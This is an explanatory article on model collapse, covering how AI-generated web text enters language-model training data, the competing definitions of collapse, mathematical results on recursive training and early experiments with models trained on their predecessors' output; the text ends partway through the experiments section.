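# How Much AI-Generated Web Text Harms Later Language Models

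## How AI text enters training data, and what counts as harm

Developers build a large language model, a program that continues text, by training it to predict an enormous quantity of existing writing, most of it collected from the public web. Since ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, people have used such models to write product pages, forum answers, articles and other online text, so each new collection from the web includes the output of earlier models. Many researchers worry that this recycling makes later models worse. The worry is usually called *model collapse*, a term that covers several different predictions, from models becoming useless to models still improving, but more slowly than they would have on human writing.

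*Synthetic text* is text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. Developers often add it to their training data on purpose. When it gets in without the developer choosing it, this is called *contamination*.

### From web page to training token

Many developers start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that publishes free copies of billions of web pages. They often keep their next steps secret, but the Allen Institute for AI publishes its whole procedure. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives counts for nearly every step.

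The Olmo team began with 252.6 billion documents from 104 Common Crawl releases through the end of 2024. Raw web pages are full of menus, scripts and markup, so the team first used a tool to extract the readable text. *DataComp-LM* (2024), whose recipe the team largely follows, reports that two better extraction tools each raised a composite benchmark score by at least 2.5 points over the text that Common Crawl extracts itself. The team then used simple rules to remove pages that came from blocklisted sites, were too short or too long, were full of symbols or repeated phrases, or were not in English. About 15 percent of the documents, or 38.8 billion, remained.

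Exact duplicates made up 67 percent of the pool. After the team removed these, along with near-duplicates and long boilerplate passages, 9.7 billion documents remained. Duplicates make a model more likely to memorise text and reduce the variety of its training data.

Next, one classifier sorted the pages into 24 topics and another scored them for quality. Developers use this kind of *quality filter* to drop low-scoring pages and repeat high-scoring ones. In one example from the Olmo team, the bottom 40 percent of pages is removed and the top 5 percent appears seven times. The quality classifier's examples of good text came partly from OpenHermes-2.5, UltraChat and WildChat, collections that consist largely of chatbot answers. A filter trained on such examples may well favour fluent AI-generated text, and none of the steps the team describes for web pages checks whether a person or a model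 wrote them.

Finally, the team mixed in other sources. Web pages made up 76.1 percent of the 5.93 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), academic PDFs 13.6 percent and computer code 6.9 percent. The rest came from mathematical pages, scientific papers and Wikipedia. Other developers add e-books.

Pretraining itself is one long guessing exercise. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers so that the token that really came next becomes more probable. Xie and Hu (2026), in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, give the standard formula, in which the probability of a whole text is the product of these guesses:

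p(x) = p(x₁) × p(x₂ | x₁) × p(x₃ | x₁, x₂) × …

*Test loss* is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each actual next token in human text it did not train on. *Perplexity* is e raised to that loss. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens. Lower is better for both measures. Some developers average the loss per byte of text instead of per token, as the Olmo team does for its small-scale tests, because different models split text into tokens differently.

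Every body of text has a *tail* of rare words, obscure facts and unusual styles. Test loss is an average, and the tail contributes little to it, so a model can get worse at the tail while its test loss improves.

### How model output comes back

AI text can enter training data when someone asks a chatbot for a recipe or a bug fix and posts the answer online. A crawler copies the page, the page passes the filters, and a later model trains on it. A *generation* is one cycle of training a model, producing text with it, and adding that text to the next model's training data.

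*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its base model, DeepSeek-V3, on plain web pages and e-books and added no synthetic text. Some of the web pages, however, contained many answers from OpenAI's models. The developers thought their model might have gained knowledge from those answers, so contamination may help a model as well as harm it.

In this case, OpenAI's output went into a competitor's model, whereas most studies follow a single model that trains on its own output. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, represent the web more closely, as a network of many models, both old and new, that learn from one another. They describe the AI-written part of scraped web data as "a significant fraction" but give no number.

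Researchers who reproduce the loop in a laboratory must decide what to do with the old data. *Collapse or Thrive?* (Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares three designs. Under *replace*, each new model trains only on new synthetic text, and all earlier data is discarded. Under *accumulate*, the new synthetic text is added to all earlier data, human and synthetic, and the next model trains on everything. Under a *fixed budget*, the data accumulates in the same way, but each model trains on a sample of constant size. Replace is the least realistic design, because training a model doesn't remove older text from the web. The problem with accumulate is that it assumes computing power grows as fast as the data.

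### What researchers mean by model collapse

The term "model collapse" became famous through a 2024 *Nature* article by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, which included an experiment with a small language model trained repeatedly on model output. The article describes collapse as a degenerative process in which generated data pollute the next generation's training set. In "early" collapse, the model starts to lose the tail of the original data distribution. In "late" collapse, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and often varies far less. The term therefore covers very different kinds of harm, and later papers applied it to others.

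Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) reviewed 28 papers by hand for *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* and found eight definitions of model collapse. Many of the papers did not state a definition explicitly, and some switched between several. The table sorts the eight definitions by how bad the outcome would be.

| "Collapse" means that… | What that would amount to |
|---|---|
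| Test loss rises sharply and severely | Catastrophe, though papers often leave "severely" undefined |
| Test loss grows without limit over the generations | Catastrophe in the end |
| The variety of the output shrinks towards zero | Catastrophe in the end |
| Test loss is higher, by any amount, than with human data alone | Slower progress, perhaps trivially so |
| Extra data lowers the loss by less than the usual scaling law predicts | Slower progress |
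| Whole kinds of content vanish or blur together | Partial damage |
| Rare content disappears | Damage to the tail |
| Models produce content with no basis in the original data | Damage to reliability |

A scaling law describes how loss falls as data or model size grows. If collapse means that loss falls less than this law predicts, a model can count as collapsed and still be better than every earlier model.

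Because "collapse" is loosely defined, researchers can agree on the data and still disagree about whether it shows collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues describe one such case. Alemohammad and colleagues (2023) trained an image generator over several generations on a growing mixture of real and generated pictures. Its error score doubled by the fifth generation and then levelled off. They called this collapse because the score had got worse. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) cited the same curve as evidence that accumulating data avoids collapse, because the score had stopped getting worse.

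Definitions based on what happens "in the end" also leave out how long that takes. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate the time for the simplest mathematical model of the loop, which draws samples from a histogram, rebuilds the histogram from those samples, and repeats until only one outcome is left. The expected number of generations before this total collapse is proportional to the number of samples drawn each time multiplied by the entropy of the starting histogram, a measure of how spread out it is. Public text is roughly a quadrillion tokens, so by this estimate humanity could train trillions of models before total collapse became visible. This is reassuring about total collapse but not about the loss of rare items. In the same model, an item that occurs exactly once in the data has about a 37 percent chance of vanishing in the next generation.

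Their forecast is similar. They don't expect test loss to rise catastrophically or without limit. They do expect some of the tail of the data distribution to disappear, without knowing how much or how fast, and they think scaling laws may change. They gave more weight to studies whose conditions resemble real pretraining, where computing power, data and filtering all improve and the old human text stays available. This weighting is a judgment, and Schaeffer, Kazdan and their co-author Koyejo also helped write the accumulation experiments it relies on. They acknowledge a larger gap in the research. The work comparing replacing old data with adding to it measures average loss, and they knew of no work connecting the other kinds of damage to how data accumulate over time.

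The position paper did not settle the definition of collapse. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) notes that the field still has no general one. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) adds another definition, in which collapse occurs when a single chain of models becomes practically certain to end up some fixed distance from the truth. Its reason is sensible: a developer runs one chain and never sees the average of many. *Position: the Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026), which concerns communities whose languages have little text online, acknowledges relying on changed scaling laws in one part of its argument and on the lost tail in another. Xie and Hu still describe collapse as "generally considered irreversible" and write that even a small proportion of synthetic data can cause it. They also call it inevitable for models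 that train only on synthetic data, which is much easier to defend. Researchers disagree about whether anything similar holds for a mixed and filtered web.

### Three tests of harm

A developer whose crawl contains AI-generated text must decide what to compare a model trained on it with before calling that model worse. This is a more practical problem than choosing among eight definitions, and there are three natural comparisons.

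The *predecessor test* checks whether the new model is worse than the one before it. It is the test closest to the popular fear that models will decay.

The *equal-tokens test* checks whether the new model is worse than one trained on the same number of human-written tokens. It measures how much worse synthetic text is than human text for training, though that much human text may not exist. Wu and colleagues use this comparison to define collapse. In their verbal definition, a model has collapsed when its error is "significantly larger" than that of a model trained on equally many natural samples. Their formula is much stricter because it requires the ratio of the two errors to grow without limit, so a model whose error stayed at twice the other's would not count as collapsed.

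Under the *deletion test*, synthetic text is harmful if the new model is worse than one trained on the same data with the synthetic pages removed. Of the three tests, this one reflects the choice a developer actually faces, assuming the synthetic pages can be found.

The answers can differ, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose the old model trained on 1 trillion human tokens, and a new crawl yields 1.5 trillion human tokens and 0.5 trillion synthetic ones.

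| Model | Training text | Test loss | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 1.0 trillion human | 2.50 | 12.2 |
| New model | 1.5 trillion human + 0.5 trillion synthetic | 2.40 | 11.0 |
| Equal-tokens comparison | 2.0 trillion human | 2.35 | 10.5 |
| Deletion comparison | 1.5 trillion human | 2.43 | 11.4 |

The new model beats its predecessor, 2.40 against 2.50. It also beats the model trained after deletion, so deleting the synthetic pages would have been a mistake. It fails only the equal-tokens test, by 0.05. The half-trillion synthetic tokens helped, but less than the same amount of human writing would have. Whether AI text harmed or improved this model therefore depends on which comparison is used.

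Real data can also fail the deletion test. Kazdan and colleagues fine-tuned a small Google model, Gemma 2 2B, on different blends of human and synthetic examples. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small, specialised set.) Adding a modest number of synthetic examples lowered the test loss when there were 1,024 human examples or fewer, but adding synthetic examples almost always raised it when there were more. That threshold is specific to the model and dataset, so it can't be used to predict when synthetic text in a web crawl would become harmful. The result does show that whether synthetic text helps or harms can depend on how much human text a developer already has.

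A model can fail all three tests without "collapsing". Schaeffer and colleagues discuss an example from linear regression, which fits a straight-line relation to data. A line fitted to human data is used to generate new data, which are added to the existing data before the next fit, and the process repeats. The test error rises each time and approaches π²/6, or about 1.64, times the error of the first fit. Because the error has a limit, the model has not collapsed under the definition that requires unlimited growth. Yet each new fit is slightly worse than the one before, and worse than a fit to the original human data alone. The gap is larger against a fit to equally many human data points, because that error would have kept shrinking. The set-up is harsher than the web in one respect, since no new human data ever arrive.

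A developer could run each of the three tests on something other than average loss, such as rare facts or how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. A crawl that passes on test loss might fail on these measures.

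## What the mathematics predicts

Theorists study what happens when a model trains on its own output by using much simpler models, such as bell curves, straight lines and tables of word frequencies, because nobody can solve the equations for a large language model. With these simpler models, they can calculate the error of every generation.

### A bell curve fitted to its own samples

The mean and variance completely describe a Gaussian distribution, or bell curve. The mean is its centre, and the variance is the average squared distance from the centre. The loop starts with n real samples. A program fits a curve to them, draws n new samples from that curve, fits another curve to those, and so on. The usual fitting method, maximum likelihood, picks the curve that makes the observed samples most probable. For a Gaussian, that curve's mean is the average of the samples, and its variance is their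 average squared distance from that average.

This procedure loses a little variance each time. Suppose the current curve has mean μ and variance σ². The average squared distance of n new samples from μ is, in expectation, σ². But the next fit measures distances from the samples' own average, which by chance lies slightly to one side of μ. Measuring from there makes the result smaller by exactly the square of that gap, and the expected squared gap is σ²/n. So

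expected new variance = σ² − σ²/n = σ² (1 − 1/n)

When each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, each fit multiplies the expected variance by 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of samples. With n = 100, about 37 percent of the original variance (0.99^100) is expected to remain after 100 fits.

Kazdan and colleagues worked out the same sum for accumulate. At the kth fit the pool holds k batches, and the newest batch is only 1/k of it. The pool's average therefore moves only 1/k as far as it would under replace, and the squared gap is k² times smaller:

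expected new variance = σ² (1 − 1/(n k²))

These factors approach 1 so quickly that their product does not shrink to zero. It tends to sin(x)/x, where x = π/√n, by Euler's product formula for sine. For n = 100, the limit is about 98 percent.

| Fit number | Variance left under replace | Variance left under accumulate | Human share of the accumulated pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 100% |
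| 2 | 98.0% | 98.8% | 50% |
| 10 | 90.4% | 98.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 36.6% | 98.4% | 1% |
| Limit | 0% | 98.4% | 0% |

When data accumulate across generations, the first fit, which uses only human data, causes 1.0 of the 1.6 percentage points lost. All the synthetic generations together cause the other 0.6, even though human data shrink to a negligible share of the pool.

The chance gaps that reduce the variance also move the curve's mean, so the mean's expected squared drift equals the variance lost. In the example, the expected squared drift is 63 percent of the original variance after 100 fits under replace, and never more than 1.6 percent under accumulate.

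The 37 percent figure is an average over many chains. Each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a few chains that keep much more variance than the rest raise the average. The median chain keeps only about 13 percent. Estimating the variance by dividing by n − 1 instead of n removes the shrinkage on average, but Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance still goes to zero under replace. In *Context Collapse*, a master's thesis from Munich, Ott (2025) extends results of this kind from averages to single chains, where they hold with near-certainty, and finds that collapse occurs unless the data grow fast enough or the old data stay in use. In the Gaussian case, the expected loss stays bounded if the batch size grows with the square of the generation number. According to *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse*, the data must grow even faster when the fitting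 method is biased.

As in the earlier histogram loop, the damage builds slowly when the sample size n is large. If each generation's data replaces the previous generation's, it takes about n generations to lose 63 percent of the variance. Rare facts are again damaged faster, because the effective sample size for a fact that appears on ten pages is closer to ten than to the trillions of tokens in the dataset.

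Accumulating data doesn't always keep the error bounded. Kazdan and colleagues analyse kernel density estimation, which draws a small bump of fixed width w around every data point and adds the bumps together. Samples from the result are slightly blurred copies of the data, with w² of extra variance. At step k, the newest batch is 1/k of the pool, so the pool's variance grows by w²/k. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so the estimate keeps spreading out forever, although very slowly. Kazdan and colleagues prove that the spread stays finite if the bumps get narrower at a suitable rate as data accumulate.

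Sampling errors are random and partly cancel, so their contributions shrink as 1/k² at generation k and have a finite sum. The blurring pushes in the same direction every time, so its contributions shrink only as 1/k, and their sum grows without limit. The reassuring Gaussian result would therefore not apply if every generation of language models overused the same phrases.

### Straight lines and the factor of π²/6

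Linear regression gives a similar answer for a model that makes predictions. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) analyses a version in which each output is a weighted sum of d inputs plus random noise of variance σ². The first model learns the weights from T real examples. It then produces new outputs for the same inputs, with new noise, and the next model learns from those. The test error is the error on real data beyond the unavoidable noise.

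Dohmatob, Feng and Kempe, in *Model Collapse Demystified*, had already solved the replace case. After g generations,

error under replace = g × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The first model's error is σ²d/(T − d − 1), and each generation adds the same amount again. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved that under accumulate,

error under accumulate = (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/g²) × σ²d / (T − d − 1)

The sum in brackets never exceeds π²/6, which explains the limit of about 1.64 in the earlier regression example. After 50 generations, the error is 50 times the first model's under replace and 1.63 times under accumulate. As with the bell curve, accumulating limits the error because generation i's data make up only 1/i of the pool when they are added. This scales their noise by 1/i, which becomes 1/i² when the error is squared. In the Gaussian table, the limiting loss of 1.64 points is likewise 1.64 times the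 loss from the first fit.

To check whether accumulate does better only because its later models get more data, Gerstgrasser and colleagues also consider a design that discards all old data but makes each new synthetic dataset as large as the accumulated pool would have been. The error then grows with the logarithm of the number of generations, which is far slower than under replace but still without limit. Extra synthetic data therefore slow the damage, but accumulate limits it by also keeping the old data.

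*Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (Dey and Donoho, 2024) extends the bound to a large family of standard statistical models, including logistic regression. It shows that when datasets are large, all these models behave the same way when measured in suitable units. The proof assumes that the model has the right general form, so the model's only errors come from limited data.

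The bound of π²/6 compares each model's error with the first model's, while the equal-tokens test compares it with the error of a model trained on the same amount of human data. After 100 generations, the accumulated model has 1.63 times the first model's error, but a model trained on 100 batches of human data would have about a hundredth of the first model's error. The accumulated model's error is therefore roughly 160 times what it could have been, and the ratio keeps growing with each generation. This model has avoided collapse by the definition of Gerstgrasser and colleagues but has collapsed by the formula of Wu and colleagues.

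### Missing tails and flat learning curves

The analyses so far assume that synthetic data are noisy but otherwise faithful copies of the original data. Real AI text also leaves things out. In *A Tale of Tails*, Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues (2024) calculate how these omissions affect scaling laws.

Word frequencies roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th most common word occurs with probability proportional to i^(−β), for some β above 1. A few words are very common, and many are rare. The same kind of distribution can also describe facts or skills.

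The simplest learner in the paper just memorises. It gives the right answer for every item in its training data and fails on all others. With T examples, it has probably met every item whose probability is above about 1/T, which covers the ranks up to roughly T^(1/β). Its error is the total probability of everything rarer:

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β)

With β = 1.5, the error falls as T^(−1/3), so eight times as much data halves it.

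Now suppose the training examples come from an AI model that never produces anything rarer than rank k. This can happen because the model saw too little data itself, or because of how people run it. Chatbots often choose only among the most probable next tokens, which keeps the text sensible but cuts off the tail. The error becomes

error ≈ T^(−(β−1)/β) + k^(−(β−1))

The added term doesn't depend on T, so more AI text can't reduce it. With β = 1.5 and k = 10,000, it is about 0.01. The learning curve flattens after about a million AI examples, while human examples would keep improving the model.

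If each model trains only on the output of the one before, every generation adds another such term, so the error again grows in proportion to the number of generations. The terms are small when the earlier models trained on far more data than the new one, so a small model can learn from the text of a much larger one with little loss. Dohmatob and colleagues found the predicted flattening in a small neural network that learned to compute greatest common divisors from another network's answers. It failed to learn some of the divisors that a network trained on correct answers had learned.

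Even a small share of human text eventually ends the plateau. If the human share is h, the plateau lasts until about k^β/h examples, and the error then falls as though only the human examples counted. In the example above, with 1 percent human text, the error is flat from about 1 million to 100 million examples and then starts to fall again. At that point, deleting the synthetic examples would make little difference. The recovery is this sharp for questions with a single right answer. When several continuations are possible, as in most writing, the paper's error curve is more gradual.

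### Strong Model Collapse

*Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025) proves a more alarming theorem that seems to contradict this one. In a regression setting, even a tiny share of synthetic data, such as one example in a thousand, can lead to collapse, which here means that larger and larger training sets stop improving the model.

The two results differ because they assume different faults in the synthetic data. In *A Tale of Tails*, the AI examples are incomplete but correct, so human examples can fill the gaps. In *Strong Model Collapse*, some of the AI examples are wrong, and human examples have to outweigh the errors.

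A simple regression shows how this works. Human outputs follow one set of weights, and synthetic outputs follow a slightly different set. The learner can't tell them apart and fits a single line to everything. If a share s of the examples is synthetic, more data bring the fitted weights closer and closer to a blend, with a proportion s of the synthetic weights and 1 − s of the human ones. Let D be the error of someone who used the synthetic weights alone. The blend is off by a proportion s of that difference, and squaring gives

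lowest reachable error = s² × D

More data can't lower this floor, because every new batch contains the same proportion of wrong examples.

The floor may be extremely low, however. With one synthetic example in a thousand, it is a millionth of D, which matters only when a model's remaining error is small enough for that amount to be a noticeable part of it. The next table shows how the comparison changes with the amount of data. It uses invented figures: 1,000 inputs, noise variance 1, D = 0.01, and 10 percent synthetic examples. The errors are approximate and in millionths.

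| Total examples | All human (equal tokens) | 10% synthetic | Synthetic examples deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 11,100 |
| 10 million | 100 | 200 | 111 |
| 1 billion | 1 | 101 | 1.1 |

Deleting the synthetic examples makes the model worse when there are 100,000 examples, because it needs all the available data, but improves it when there are 10 million. The break-even point is about 1.1 million examples. Kazdan and colleagues saw a similar reversal when they fine-tuned Gemma 2.

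In this example no model is worse than its predecessor, because the error in the mixed column keeps falling towards its floor. The theorem describes lost progress, which is greatest for developers with the most data. The "one in a thousand" figure does not mark the point at which a language model starts to decay.

The result assumes that the synthetic examples are wrong by an amount that doesn't shrink as the training set grows, that their share stays constant, and that the learner keeps giving them a fixed weight instead of gradually learning to ignore them. If the models that write synthetic text improve, both D and the floor fall.

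The theorists also studied a simplified neural network whose size they could vary, and found that larger models can make the damage worse. Above the interpolation threshold, the size at which a model can fit its training data exactly, larger models may reduce the damage but don't remove it entirely. This threshold can be extremely high for very large datasets, so a developer can't assume a model is above it.

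### When fresh human text keeps arriving

Two papers from 2026 assume that people keep writing. In both, each round adds a mixture of new human data and output from earlier models, and the data isn't labeled by source. Below, h is the human share of the new data.

*Learning from Synthetic Data* (Amin, Bie and colleagues, 2026) begins with the task of estimating an average. The learner pools all the human and synthetic data collected so far and gives every example equal weight. The estimate approaches the true average as long as h, the human share of the new data, is above zero. When h is more than half, the squared error falls in proportion to 1/t, where t is the number of rounds, the same rate as with purely human data. When h is less than half, the error falls more slowly, in proportion to 1/t^(2h).

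The slowdown occurs because the synthetic examples repeat the learner's old mistakes. Only the human examples in each new batch move the estimate back towards the truth, and each batch is a smaller fraction of the pool than the one before. With a human share of 10 percent, the squared error after t rounds falls as 1/t^0.2, so halving it takes 32 times as many rounds, compared with twice as many when the human share is a majority.

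Equal weighting is also not always best. If all data after the first round are synthetic, the average of all the data ends up with 1.64 times the squared error of the first round's average. Amin and colleagues prove that giving extra weight to the first round also helps at some synthetic shares below 100 percent. A developer would only need to know when each text was written, and could give more weight to text from before November 2022 without trying to detect AI writing.

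Ignoring the source of the labels can fail outright in classification. Suppose the task is to find the cut-off point on a line that separates "no" from "yes". Each new example gets its true label with probability h and the previous model's label otherwise. The learner picks the cut-off that makes the fewest mistakes on all the labels so far, a standard method called empirical risk minimisation. Amin and colleagues prove that once more than half of the labels are synthetic, this method's error can stop falling, no matter how many rounds follow.

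For example, suppose the first model sets its cut-off slightly too far to the left because no training example fell in a small stretch of the line. It will then mislabel every later example in that stretch. If 60 percent of the new labels come from models that repeat the mistake, most of the new labels there will be wrong, and each further round will strengthen the error, so it persists where the early data was sparse.

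The data still contain the information needed to correct the learner's errors. In this setting the learner can keep its earlier models, and if a label disagrees with the model that could have produced it, the label must be true. Amin and colleagues construct two algorithms that reach zero error in the limit for a very broad class of classification problems, as long as fewer than 100 percent of the labels are synthetic. The analysis ignores how much computation the algorithms need, so it proves that a solution exists but doesn't show how to train a language model.

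Bakshi and Chakraborty (2026), in *From Collapse to Improvement*, study something closer to text. Their model estimates the probabilities of the next token after a given context by counting how often each token follows it. Each round it sees only a new batch of n examples, drawn partly from human writing and partly from the previous model, and discards the old batch. Let R₀ be the error of the first model, which saw n human examples. With constant n, the error in round t is

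R(t) = R₀ + (1 − 1/n) × (1 − h)² × R(t − 1)

R₀ appears again because every finite batch adds new sampling error. The rest of the error is inherited from the previous model, and the human text multiplies that inherited error by (1 − h)². For large n, the total error settles at R₀ / (h(2 − h)). If h is zero, it instead keeps growing, roughly as n times R₀.

R₀ is also the error of a model trained on n human examples, so these figures are also the results of the equal-tokens test. For the deletion test, removing the synthetic part leaves hn human examples and an error of R₀/h.

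| Human share of each batch | Long-run error with the synthetic text | Error after deleting it |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.01 × R₀ | 1.11 × R₀ |
| 50% | 1.33 × R₀ | 2 × R₀ |
| 10% | 5.3 × R₀ | 10 × R₀ |
| 1% | 50 × R₀ | 100 × R₀ |

In this mathematical model, synthetic text always fails the equal-tokens test and always passes the deletion test. It helps because the previous language model learned from earlier human text that the new one never sees. A developer who had kept that human text would do better to use it, because the synthetic text is only an imperfect copy.

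The results improve further when batches grow. If h stays above some fixed level and n increases without limit, at any speed, the error goes to zero. The error can also go to zero when the human share shrinks towards zero. Bakshi and Chakraborty prove that this happens if the sum of h over all rounds is infinite and the sum of 1/n is finite. For example, h can fall as 1/t if n grows as t². The number of human examples per round then still increases, in proportion to t.

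This result seems to conflict with *Strong Model Collapse*, where a tiny synthetic share was enough to stop progress. Bakshi and Chakraborty assume that synthetic text is a faithful sample from the latest model, so as that model approaches the truth, its output does too, and D shrinks to zero. *Strong Model Collapse* keeps D fixed. The disagreement is therefore about whether the faults in AI text fade as models improve.

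Bakshi and Chakraborty also calculate the effect of first removing AI text with an imperfect detector. Suppose 10 percent of a batch is human-written, and the detector discards a tenth of the human text and keeps a fifth of the AI text. The human share rises from 10 to 33 percent, but only 27 percent of the batch is left. Putting these numbers into their formula gives a long-run error of 6.7 times R₀, compared with 5.3 times R₀ without a detector. But if the developer can refill the batch to its original size with more filtered text, the error drops to 1.8 times R₀. So in this model, filtering reduces the error when text is plentiful and computing power is the limit, but increases it when text is scarce.

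Detection also gets harder as models improve. Any detector's false positive and false negative rates add up to at least 1 minus the total variation distance, a measure of how much the model's output differs from human writing. As that distance approaches zero, even the best detector's performance approaches random guessing.

### Which assumptions fit the web

The web keeps its old text and gains new human writing, so it fits neither replace nor the closed version of accumulate, in which every new example is synthetic. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) proves that a simple language model always collapses when trained only on synthetic data. It also finds that the amount of synthetic data needs careful limits when the original human data are mixed in. The two 2026 papers are closer to a web crawl because they add new human data each round without marking it as human.

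A network of many models resembles the web more closely than a single chain does. Wu and colleagues prove that the error in such a network stays under control if every model receives information, directly or through other models, from a stable source such as human writing. Models trained on general web crawls meet this condition, but a group of models trained only on each other's output would not.

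The assumption of faithful sampling is much more doubtful. It underlies the Gaussian results, the factor of π²/6 and the recovery proved by Bakshi and Chakraborty. But the AI text people post comes from chatbots that developers have trained to be helpful and polite, and that often run with settings that favour probable words, so it isn't a random sample from a model's estimate of human writing. Its differences from human writing are persistent, of the kind that *Strong Model Collapse* and *A Tale of Tails* describe, so the optimistic theorems probably understate the harm to rare content and style.

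Most of the theorems also leave out that people choose what to post. Someone who asks for a bug fix may run the code before sharing it. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* shows that retraining on synthetic data doesn't cause collapse when an outside checker, such as a person or a better model, adds information by vetting the data. Choosing what to post is a weak and uneven check of this kind. It works better for code, which people can test by running it, than for a plausible paragraph of history.

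Many of the theorems describe what happens after unlimited generations or with unlimited data, but the web has seen only a few generations of chatbots since 2022. *Strong Model Collapse* also requires a constant share of AI text, and the share on the web has changed. Most of the simple models could represent the truth perfectly with enough data, whereas a language model is always an approximation, and its errors may repeat from one generation to the next like the blurring in kernel density estimation. However, *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that one round of large-scale training on synthetic text doesn't necessarily raise the loss, and that the outcome depends heavily on the kind of synthetic text.

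## Experiments in which each model learns only from the one before

Several research teams have run the loop on real language models, usually for three to twenty generations. The harshest experiments use the replace design. Some newer experiments include human text or connect several models, which helps show which part of the set-up causes the damage.

### The 2024 *Nature* experiment

For their *Nature* article, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a language model from Meta, on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles. The model has 125 million parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), which was already tiny in 2024. Fine-tuning lowered its perplexity on held-out articles from 115 to 34.

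They then split the training articles into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block. These continuations made up a synthetic dataset as large as the original, and the next model trained on that alone. They repeated this for nine generations and ran the whole chain five times.

*Training on Generated Data Skews Model Performance*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that perplexity had risen to about 53 by generation 9. The article it summarizes reports an increase of 20 to 28 points. Fine-tuning on real articles had lowered test loss by 1.22, and the nine synthetic generations raised it again by about 0.44. The last model was clearly worse than the first, but it still predicted Wikipedia far better than OPT-125m had before fine-tuning.

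In a second variant, a random 10 percent of the original data went back into the training set at every generation. Perplexity reached only about 37, a rise in test loss of 0.08. A little human text seems to have prevented about four-fifths of the damage, but the two variants aren't strictly comparable because this one also used ten passes over the data in each generation instead of five.

The article shows what successive models wrote after a passage about medieval church towers. The first model continued writing about architecture, with some muddled dates. The generation 5 model listed languages, and the generation 9 model listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Language models often repeat themselves, so the team also tried penalising repeated phrases while the models wrote. That made the later models even worse, and perplexity doubled.

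Shumailov and colleagues also used the first model to measure how probable the later models' text was. Over the generations, more of the text became highly probable, which fits the loss of the tail. But some of it was so improbable that the first model would never have produced it. So the later models lost variety and also added their own mistakes, which the models after them then learned.

The team generated text with five-way beam search, which keeps the five most probable partial continuations at each step and finally outputs the most probable one. This made the narrowing worse, because even a model that had learned Wikipedia perfectly would lose rare words and phrases this way. The main experiment is close to a worst case because it used a tiny model, no human data and a generation method that avoids rare text. It confirms that errors pass from one language model to the next through text,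 but we can't infer from it how fast a model trained on the web would decline.

### Variety and rare words go first

*Characterizing Model Collapse in Large Language Models* (Gambetta, Gezici and colleagues, 2024) summarises two other early experiments, which looked directly at how varied the text was. In *Large Language Models Suffer from Their Own Output* (2023), Briesch, Sobania and Rothlauf found that replacing all the data in each generation eventually reduced diversity to a single point. When each generation's data was added to the existing dataset instead, diversity held up for as many as 50 generations. *The Curious Decline of Linguistic Diversity* (Guo and colleagues, 2024) measured variety in vocabulary, sentence structure and meaning across news summaries, scientific abstracts and stories. Variety fell most in the tasks that called for more creativity. This makes sense, since a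 story has no source article limiting what it can say, as a news summary does.

Alemohammad and colleagues, whose disputed image experiment was described earlier, compared three training loops for image generators. One used only generated pictures, one combined them with a fixed set of real pictures, and one added fresh real pictures in each round. They concluded that the fixed set delayed the decline and that only fresh real pictures prevented it.

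Gambetta and colleagues ran their own loop on Llama-2-7B, a Meta model 56 times the size of OPT-125m. They took 1,000 documents from Wikipedia, BBC news or scientific abstracts, cut each to 64 tokens and had the model extend it to 128. The model then trained on the results, and the cycle repeated ten times. The model's vocabulary became more repetitive on all three kinds of text. Its scores also fell on HellaSwag, which tests whether a model can pick the sensible ending for a passage from four options.

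To track changes in content, the team drew networks of the nouns and verbs that occur together in a sentence. These networks shrank over the generations, and one Wikipedia example ended up with two words. The models also assigned more and more of the next-token probability to a single candidate.

Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally (2024) prove in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* that when each model trains only on the previous model's output, the time to forget a word is roughly proportional to how often it occurred in the original corpus. Models may lose knowledge unevenly too. In *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe models that become less accurate about facts while still writing fluently.

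### Some human text holds up better

Kovač, Perez and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs*, tested whether the kind of human text matters. Their design, a fixed budget with fresh human data, is much milder than the replace design. The first model fine-tunes on 8,000 human texts, such as tweets or Reddit posts. Each generation then adds 4,000 texts to a growing pool, some synthetic and the rest newly sampled human writing. The next model trains on 4,000 texts drawn from that pool.

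Each chain ran for 20 generations. Every generation started from an untouched base model, chosen at random from four with roughly 1 to 1.7 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it with LoRA, which trains a small add-on and leaves the base model's own parameters unchanged. They generated text at a sampling temperature of 1.5, which makes unlikely tokens more probable, and with a "min-p" of 0.2, which excludes every token less than a fifth as probable as the most likely one. This experiment therefore also cut off the tail of the distribution, though less severely than beam search.

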